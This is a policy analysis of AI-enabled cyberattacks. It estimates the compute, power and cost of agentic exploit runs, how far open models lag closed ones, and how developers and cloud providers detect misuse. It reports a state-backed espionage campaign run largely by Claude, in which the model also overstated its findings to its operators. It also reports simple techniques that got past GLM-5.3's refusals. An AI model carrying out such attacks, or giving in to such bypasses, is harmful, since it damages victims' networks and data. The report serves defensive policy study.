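DeepSeek V4-Pro's runs were cheap, but it got less far through The Last Ones than the other models in the table. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models on other companies' servers, so the true computing costs may differ.

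The Mythos Preview figure is out of line with the others because of how companies charge for tokens. They charge the most for text that a model writes, less for new text that it reads, and the least for text that it has already read, since the server has stored ("cached") most of that work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3's prices as $4.40 per million tokens for output, $1.40 for new input and $0.26 for cached input. An agent rereads its own history at nearly every step, so most of its tokens are cached input.

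At those prices, 100 million tokens would cost $440 if the model had written all of them. If 90% were cached, 7% were new input and 3% were output, the same run would cost $46, which matches AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. The $12,500 estimate for Mythos Preview appears to apply the output price to every token, which would make it an upper limit. Reducing it in the same proportion, from $440 to $46, gives about $1,300 per run. Three of the ten runs succeeded, so each completed attack would have cost about $4,400 rather than $42,000.

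Newer models have reached harder targets at lower cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 in compute, according to Thesis9. The average run presumably cost more, and nobody was defending the network. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on real software cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, at the same price per token. So although a given model needs more compute for harder tasks, a better model can do the same task with less.

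Exploits for real programs cost more than most range runs, but not enormously more. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote a working exploit for a heavily protected version of QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The successful run used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan ran four agents at once, so the full cost was closer to $150.

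Firefox, with about 200 million users, is a much more serious target. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 in compute each. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12. It started from flaws that Firefox's makers had already found and were about to fix, which is easier than searching for new ones.

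The $1,000 figure also leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six exploits. An attacker would have some of the same start-up costs but would pay them only once. Even Epoch AI's full bill was about a thousandth of the estimated $100 million cost of training GPT-4.

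### From tokens to electricity

These prices are a poor guide to the number of chips involved. The same 100 million tokens cost about 70 times as much with Opus as with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and much of that difference may come from profit margins and discounts. Estimating the computation directly is a better way to find out what a government might be able to see.

Running a model takes about two operations per token for each active parameter, compared with six in training:

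FLOP = 2 × active parameters × tokens

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each have 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but only 40 billion are active for any one token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a run of 100 million tokens takes 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train GLM-5.

A server with eight H100s is rated at about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips usually get much less done when running a model than when training one. If the server achieves 10% of its rated speed, the run takes 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. At 10.2 kilowatts, the server uses 28 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as an average US household uses in a day.

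The next table shows what happens when an attacker makes many such runs in a 30-day month.

| Runs per month | Servers kept busy | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | less than 1 | 4 kW |
| 1,000 | 4 | 39 kW |
| 10,000 | 39 | 390 kW |
| 100,000 | 390 | 3.9 MW |

Even 100,000 runs a month would draw less than a sixth of the power used to train GPT-4. They would cost about $4.6 million a month at GLM-5.2's prices, so most attackers would run out of money long before their electricity use stood out.

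The estimate leaves out several things that could raise it:

- Cooling and other equipment would add perhaps 10 to 25%, going by the power figures in the previous section.
- A lone attacker may use the chips less efficiently. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, and it spends most of its time waiting for them. Large providers handle many customers' requests together, so each fetch serves all of them. At 1% utilisation the run would take 28 hours and up to 280 kilowatt-hours.
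- The model may not fit on the server. Stored at one byte per parameter, it takes up 753 gigabytes, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. The attacker would need a second server, chips with more memory or a compressed version of the model.
- The formula ignores the extra work of relating each token to a long stretch of earlier text, which grows as the agent's history grows.
- It counts one run, without the failed attempts and preparation that a real attack needs.

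Caching, however, would lower the estimate, which treats every token as new. If 90% of the 100 million tokens were cached, the server would do only about a tenth of the arithmetic for them. Rental prices provide a rough check on the whole calculation. The earlier estimate for GPT-4's training implies a price of about $5 per chip-hour, so renting the server for the run's 22 chip-hours would cost about $110, which is within a factor of three of AISI's $46.

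The biggest uncertainty is the size of the closed models, which their developers don't disclose. If a frontier model had ten times as many active parameters as GLM-5.3, 100,000 runs a month would draw about 39 megawatts on average. A government could probably notice a site drawing that much power. But unless somebody has stolen the model, those runs are mixed in with other customers' work, and the developer can see them without measuring electricity.

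What counts as a "harmful scale" depends on the victims. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations have been safe from expert hackers mainly because such hackers are scarce. A software company with 50 employees may be poorly defended but escape attack because skilled attackers have better targets. If AI makes the expert work cheap, the number of skilled people no longer limits the number of attacks. Irregular gives no figures for this, but the estimates above fit its argument. With four servers and about $46,000, an attacker could make a 100-million-token attempt on each of a thousand such companies in a month.

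Premise 2 therefore fails for most ordinary targets. It is more plausible for the hardest ones, where an attacker may need billions of tokens, but a billion tokens use only about 280 kilowatt-hours in this example. An attacker would have to use about 2.5 trillion tokens a month to draw even one megawatt continuously.

### Spending more on running and less on training

Running a model takes little compute, which also weakens premise 1, because a developer can make up for some missing training compute by letting the model work longer. The philosopher Toby Ord has warned that this could undermine rules based on training compute.

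Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of about 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much compute whenever the model runs. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) later tested this tradeoff on published benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, and estimated that the same saving requires about 25 times as much compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) when the model runs.

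The example behind that number implies a somewhat lower one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP scored 70% using 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the same score, which is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude more. Both the original number and this lower one fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

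If the same exchange held for hacking, an attack that took the larger model 100 million tokens would take the smaller one 1.4 to 2.5 billion. Based on the energy example, this would use 400 to 700 kilowatt-hours and, at GLM-5.2's average price, cost roughly $650 to $1,150. The attack would also take longer, which might give defenders more time to notice it, unless the attacker could split the work into parallel attempts.

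Whether training with less compute and using more per attack saves compute overall depends on how often the model runs. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵ saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each attack then needs an extra 1 to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the saving is used up after 45,000 to 90,000 attacks. The true number is probably higher, because a smaller model usually uses less compute per token. A company with millions of customers would quickly use up the saving, but a government agency planning a few thousand attacks would keep most of it, provided the smaller model could carry them out at all.

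Using more tokens often can't make up for a weaker model. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, each model stops improving after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at any token budget. Extra tokens can't make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The point at which models stop improving has generally moved up over time, though, so newer models can make use of more tokens.

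Ord also describes an indirect route, in which a developer runs a model at great length to produce high-quality examples, then trains a better model of similar size on them. A rule that counts only training operations might miss the extra compute, because it goes into running the first model. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this are in place, since models are getting smaller for their training compute and cheaper to run, but can't tell from the data whether developers are doing it.

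These findings come from general benchmarks rather than hacking tests, and there are reasons to expect hacking to differ in both directions. AISI finds that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can by testing an exploit. They helped little on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. The latest models were still improving beyond 100 million tokens on AISI's cyber tasks. This suggests that hackers can substitute computing at run time for training to a greater extent than most users can.

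But larger models seem to get more out of each extra token on hard problems. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which may have been easier for it. Complex exploits are probably more like the SciCode problems.

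Epoch AI may have run into this limit with GLM-5.3. After the success with Firefox, its researchers spent around $100,000 on compute for similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, about 100 times the cost of a Firefox exploit, and none of them worked. It's unclear whether the model had reached the limit of its ability. Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded.

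## How soon does the same ability run on modest hardware?

In 2026, open-weight models have taken about four to seven months to match the hacking ability of the best closed models. After that, anyone can run a model with the same ability on a rented server with eight AI chips. Models small enough to run on a single gaming card are further behind. They trail the frontier by up to a year on general tests, and the evidence that they can hack is mostly about finding flaws, which is the easier part of hacking.

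### Measuring the lag

AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Epoch AI have each estimated how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. They look for closed models that performed about as well as a given open model and count the months between their releases.

For its estimate, published in July 2026, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. This held at all four difficulty levels, although only eight tasks were expert-level. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

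From these results, AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months. Those released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. AISI considers the range tests weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

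CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months. CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. Its data came from ExploitBench, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles and two older tests.

CAISI has doubts about GLM-5.2's broader coding skill, however. Z.ai places the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests of various abilities, finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Such tuning probably doesn't explain the short lag that AISI found, since AISI's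 tasks are private.

Epoch AI's estimate is for the newer GLM-5.3. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the top open model on the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, and that the best closed models had reached about the same score six to seven months earlier.

| Tester and test | Open model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
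| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.3 has a longer lag than GLM-5.2, even though it is better at hacking. The choice of tests probably explains some of this. The Cyber ECI includes several simulated networks and multi-stage attacks, and AISI also found a longer lag on its cyber range than on its short tasks. Hacking may also be a relative weakness of open models. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months between January and May 2026.

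The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests in July of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. One success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. But Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On ExploitBench, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

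### Catching up with Mythos Preview

AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The closed models it found comparable to GLM-5.2 all came out before that jump, and a lag in months is a good forecast only while the best models improve steadily.

On the Cyber ECI, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months, or until between March and June 2027, to match Mythos Preview.

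GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview much sooner, at least in building exploits. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports on tests Anthropic ran in September 2026. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in warning people about open models, but scores from other testers support its finding. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and Z.ai measured 54.4% for GLM-5.3. A gap this small means little, because CAISI's and Z.ai's scores also differ by two or three points when both test the same model, as they did with Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. On this test, then, an open model almost caught up in four months.

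GLM-5.3 seems to be further behind in carrying out whole attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That is Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leaders. Epoch AI lists a 29.2% success rate for Mythos Preview on a similar Irregular test. If the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3's rate would be at most 23%, because it never completed the other ten.

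GLM-5.3 launched in August, so Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months puts it level with the frontier of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This can be consistent with a near-tie on exploits. The frontier jumped in April, so an open model could close most of the gap to Mythos Preview and still rank level with February's models.

A claim that an open model has "reached Mythos" needs to specify which version of Mythos Preview and which test. According to Epoch AI's review of the model, some testers had an early version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Several of the tests first used to compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were also too easy to show the difference.

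### What an open model runs on

To run a model at a useful speed, a server needs to hold all of its parameters in the chips' memory:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. Digital Applied (2026) explains that these include 256 groups called experts, and that the model uses only eight of them for each token. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

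Developers usually publish a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers (two bytes each). Users can round them to eight or four bits to save memory, though this can make the model less capable.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for GLM-5.2 | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | Eight B300 chips (2,304 GB) |
| 8 | 753 GB | Eight H200 chips (1,128 GB) |
| 4 | 377 GB | Eight H100 chips (640 GB) |

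The eight-bit version therefore fits on one eight-chip server if the chips are newer than the H100. The spare memory can hold the intermediate results that the model also has to store for text it has already processed.

CAISI tested the eight-bit version, which it downloaded from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and ran on rented H200, B200 and B300 chips. It chose that version because Z.ai seems to serve it to customers. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test to check that the rounding did no serious damage. It didn't check the four-bit version, which could be noticeably worse at long attacks.

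The strongest open models aren't necessarily getting smaller. Kimi K3 has about three times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, so at eight bits per parameter it would fill roughly all the memory of two H200 servers. But GLM-5.3 builds better exploits than Kimi K3, so an attacker has little reason to prefer the larger model. Even three servers would draw only about 30 kilowatts, a small fraction of the power a training site needs.

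### Down to a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74% on the science test GPQA Diamond, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

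Epoch AI's 2026 data on general ability allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters. At four bits each, these would take up about 18 of the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes. The model scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, so the lag is around ten months. The score's margin of error is wide enough that the lag could be anything from about three months to over a year. The data are also for the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers, and a version compressed to fit on a gaming card may perform differently.

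Neither estimate measures hacking ability. If the ten-month lag also applied to hacking, and the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, a model on a gaming card could handle tasks about a quarter as long as frontier models can. That would still be enough for some attacks on badly protected systems.

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri analyses over 5,000 models from Hugging Face and finds that the size needed for a competitive score on general language tests fell by as much as tenfold in a year. If the size needed for hacking fell as fast, a model with a tenth of GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters could match it by June 2027. Stored at four bits each, those 75 billion parameters would take up 38 gigabytes, slightly more memory than one RTX 5090 has. This is a fast scenario, because tenfold is the top of Puri's range.

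Puri also simulates how much computing a malicious user would need for campaigns of social harm, and finds that many would run easily on consumer hardware. The result is weaker evidence about hacking, where a single hard step can stop an attack however much text the model produces. But it supports Puri's broader point that governments shouldn't rely mainly on compute thresholds to identify risky models.

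### What small models can find

AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models in the test mentioned earlier identified a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos Preview had found. The smallest model had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A model with 5.1 billion active parameters also worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

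The figure of 3.6 billion understates the hardware needed. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* identifies the model as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, which has about 22 billion parameters in total. At four bits per parameter, it would still need only about 11 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming cards have.

A bigger problem is how much help the models got. Besides hints, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave them snippets of code from Anthropic's published examples, so they didn't have to search an operating system for the right few lines.

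AISLE then tried to answer this objection in *System Over Model*, which describes nano-analyzer, a program that has a model scan an entire codebase without being told where to look. Models as small as GPT-OSS-20b found the FreeBSD flaw this way in repeated tests, and FreeBSD's maintainers also confirmed new bugs. This is much better evidence that small models can find real flaws. However, AISLE could recognise the known flaw when a model reported it, whereas someone searching unfamiliar code has to separate real flaws from false alarms.

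Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in finding flaws is in this sorting. The model raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging how serious a flaw is, partly because it can test whether the flaw is real by trying to build an exploit. AISLE's results fit Epoch AI's conclusion that the big jump was in exploiting flaws. They show that a skill many people associated with Mythos Preview was already widely available, but not that a small model can carry out an attack.

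Kimi K3 shows that a model can be much better at one of the two skills than the other. It is about a hundred times the size of GPT-OSS-20b, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, even though the test gave it the flaws. GLM-5.3 has both skills. Ament and colleagues report that it had to combine two flaws to break into the most recent Firefox versions, one that Mozilla was about to fix and another that nobody had published.

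Controls on compute can therefore do little to stop AI from finding software flaws, which it can already do on a gaming card. They may do more to limit exploit-building, but GLM-5.3 has a good deal of that ability and runs on a single server.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Followers catch up partly because training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, so more organisations can reach that level. Heim and Pilz call this the access effect in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of research for the policy institute GovAI. They also describe a performance effect, in which a fixed budget buys better performance over time, so the organisations that spend the most can move further ahead.

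Their example is a program that classifies images with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of almost four each year. They attribute such falls to better hardware and better algorithms. A dollar bought twice as much computation about every two years, and improved algorithms halved the computation needed for this task every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

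In this account, a big spender develops a dangerous capability first, and by the time a smaller company matches it, the big spender has a more dangerous one. This has held for hacking in 2026. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, Anthropic had already followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5. Heim and Pilz call the time before others catch up a critical period and suggest that the leader use it to warn governments and build defences.

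Their model assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency gains and that nobody changes how much they spend. They discuss several ways reality differs, two of which are especially relevant to hacking.

Some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model adds little. Breaking into a badly protected company may be such a task.

The other is that a developer can publish a model's weights, which spares everyone else the cost of training. A capability otherwise spreads slowly, as one organisation after another becomes able to afford the training, but the critical period ends for everybody as soon as one capable developer publishes. A government that wants to prolong this period by limiting compute would have to hold back every developer willing to publish, including those abroad.

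### What developers hold back

Developers of open models can also slow the spread by delaying the release of the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it withheld the weights and, according to Axios, gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It also published a record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, according to eWeek. Z.ai released the weights after evaluating the model with the partners for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

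Two weeks adds only about a tenth to a lag of four to seven months, which gives defenders a little time to repair the worst flaws. For comparison, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April, and that programme had found more than 10,000 flaws by late September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

GLM-5.3's built-in safeguards add little protection. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused requests to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks. Stronger refusals would add only limited protection, since anyone who runs an open model on their own server can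 remove them.

Newer open models may be even better at hacking. In late October, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ament and colleagues wrote that early test results showed the model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work involved in their attack on Firefox.

Some people think developers should publish such models anyway. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that defenders can use them to stop millions of attacks. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers adapt much faster than defenders such as hospitals, which can't change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

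## Where do attackers get their computing now?

In the best-documented AI-assisted hacking campaign, the attackers used the model developer's computers, and the developer caught them. Other attackers now use cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, which makes it harder for any one company to notice them. None of the attacks described here appears to have required the attackers to have their own large data centre.

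### A spying campaign on the developer's computers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using its model Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at a handful of them.

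Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the volume and timing of the requests, which at times came at several a second, far faster than people could have made them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Claude often overstated what it had found, and some of the login details it reported didn't work, so the attackers couldn't simply trust its results.

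Claude is a closed model, so the attackers needed accounts and some ordinary computers, but no AI chips. A group working for the Chinese state therefore got its computing from an American company, and limits on selling chips to China did not prevent this.

Claude's training to refuse harmful requests didn't stop the attack, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. By then the group had already stolen data and had apparently passed its access to some networks to other teams. An account ban stops attackers from using the model but doesn't remove them from networks they have already entered.

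A government monitoring chips or electricity would probably not have noticed the attack, because the attackers' requests were mixed in with other customers' work. Anthropic could notice it because it could see what the requests were for.

### Attack software that can use different models

In early July 2026, attackers used a team of AI agents against Taiwan's government. The Israeli security company Dream published its findings in August, after finding the attackers' workspace of roughly 1,400 files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers then moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy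 companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*.

In *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, Paganini (2026) describes the attackers as suspected Chinese hackers, but Dream did not attribute the attack to a particular group. Taiwan's digital ministry said it had fully investigated where the attacks came from. Its statement did not mention China (Al-Monitor, 2026).

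The attackers built their system on two open-source agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw. These programs direct a model's work but aren't models themselves. Such software can send requests to a closed model or an open one, so using it doesn't establish whose chips ran the model.

The attack probably didn't need much computing, whoever supplied it. Twelve waves of up to eight agents make at most 96 agent runs. If each run used 100 million tokens, as in AISI's range tests, on a model the size of GLM-5.2, the earlier estimates imply that the attack would have kept about three eight-chip servers busy for four days and drawn about 28 kilowatts. At GLM-5.2's prices, it would have cost about $4,400.

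Much of the FBI's warning of 5 December 2026 also concerns attack software. The main example is ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a network's defences, which attackers adopted within weeks of its release in July. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), such tools automate the steps from exploring a network to stealing data, while people choose the targets and supervise. The FBI named no victims. It also announced no arrests and didn't say who was responsible, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

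Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in an operation in which the group tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to another China-based group, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them. To trace the computing behind such attacks, investigators would also need to know which model ARTEX was using and whose servers the model was running on.

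The ARTEX tool disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. A search of internet data up to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

The 24 November statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is better evidence about the models attackers use, since it mentions cheap open models and illegally resold access. The resellers are selling the use of someone else's computing. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC predicted that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations.

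Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, says that older open models such as DeepSeek's work well enough for many attackers (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the agent needed only basic instructions and found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

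### Who could notice and who could stop it

The table sorts attacks by where the AI computing comes from.

| Source of computing | Who could notice | Who could cut it off | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with a model developer | The developer, from the requests | The developer | The 2025 espionage campaign |
| Resold or stolen access | The developer, from the requests; the rightful account holder, from unexpected use | The developer or the account holder | Attacks using the resellers that the NCSC described |
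| Rented servers | The cloud company, from the customer's identity, payments and use of the chips | The cloud company | Possible in open-model attacks, but rarely confirmed |
| The attacker's own hardware | Mainly victims and investigators, from the attack itself | Police, if they can find the machines | Possible in open-model attacks, but rarely confirmed |

When attackers use resold or stolen access, the computing still takes place on the developer's or a partner's machines. The developer can examine the requests, but the account details may point to the wrong person, and banning the account may cut off an innocent customer.

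An attacker can use an open model without running it themselves. Some companies run open models on their own servers and charge customers by the token, as in AISI's cost comparison. Such a company handles every request, so it could look for signs of an attack much as Anthropic does. A company that rents out a whole server usually knows less. It can see who pays and how hard the chips are working, but it would have to inspect the customer's activity to find out what the model is doing, which raises the privacy problem described earlier.

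Hardware that attackers own is the hardest source of computing for a government to control, because once they have the chips and the model, they don't need a supplier's approval for each use.

Victims can still notice an attack, wherever the computing comes from. According to Martin, NCSC officials say that current attack frameworks are easy to detect because they produce a lot of conspicuous activity. They warn that future frameworks may be stealthier. For now, a company monitoring its own network is more likely to spot an AI-assisted attack than a government monitoring the electricity grid.

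### What monitoring and bans have achieved

Anthropic finds misuse through automated detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. It says its investigators then study the activity, try to establish who is responsible and ban the accounts involved. The company uses what it learns to improve its safeguards, and shares relevant findings with governments and others.

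Banning accounts has stopped a considerable amount of malicious activity. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The number is a poor measure of how well the bans work, because one group may hold many accounts and nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed.

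The accounts also provided information that a register of chips could not. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they organise the AI's work, not by their technical skill. The company has updated its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious use, to detect these users. The law firm Mishcon de Reya highlights a related finding, that AI seems to let attackers with little skill work at the level of much more capable ones. If so, developers can't safely ignore customers just because they seem inexperienced.

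Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and another was a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, according to CyberScoop. So state-sponsored hackers were still using a closely monitored American service after Anthropic had exposed the earlier Chinese campaign. They either thought Claude was worth the risk of discovery or didn't expect to be caught.

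Only one of these operations, a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The others used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is some evidence that Anthropic's restrictions on its strongest models work, but not strong evidence, because Mythos Preview was available for only about half of the period and Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds.

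Monitoring by developers is also limited because each company sees only how its own models are used. Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately choose open models or other providers, so Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. Anthropic's data would show much the same thing whether an attacker switched from Claude to an open model or stopped attacking.

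### Checking who rents the chips

Know-your-customer rules require sellers to check who their customers are. Banks already do this to hinder money laundering. Under such rules, a cloud company would verify the identity and payment details of people who rent AI chips, and might ask what they want the chips for. It could then refuse known criminals and help the police find out who had rented a server used in an attack.

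The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended access controls on both compute and finance in 2026. Combining them makes sense because anyone who rents chips or buys access to a model has to pay for it. A bank or payment company might recognise a suspicious customer whom a cloud company had accepted, and blocking the customer's money could end several rentals at once. Financial checks would be less effective against an attacker who already owns the hardware.

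It is hard to judge how well cloud companies' identity checks work against AI-assisted hackers. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign by monitoring its model, and security researchers uncovered or traced the attacks in Taiwan and those that used ARTEX. The accounts of these cases don't credit identity checks with any of the discoveries. The checks may have turned other attackers away, but accounts of attacks that took place wouldn't show that.

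The biggest difficulty is that an attack takes very little computing. A rule for customers who rent thousands of chips would cover a company that trains a model, but not an attacker with four servers. To cover that attacker, cloud companies would have to check everyone who rents even one eight-chip server, including universities and small businesses. Also, each government could require these checks only from companies within its jurisdiction.

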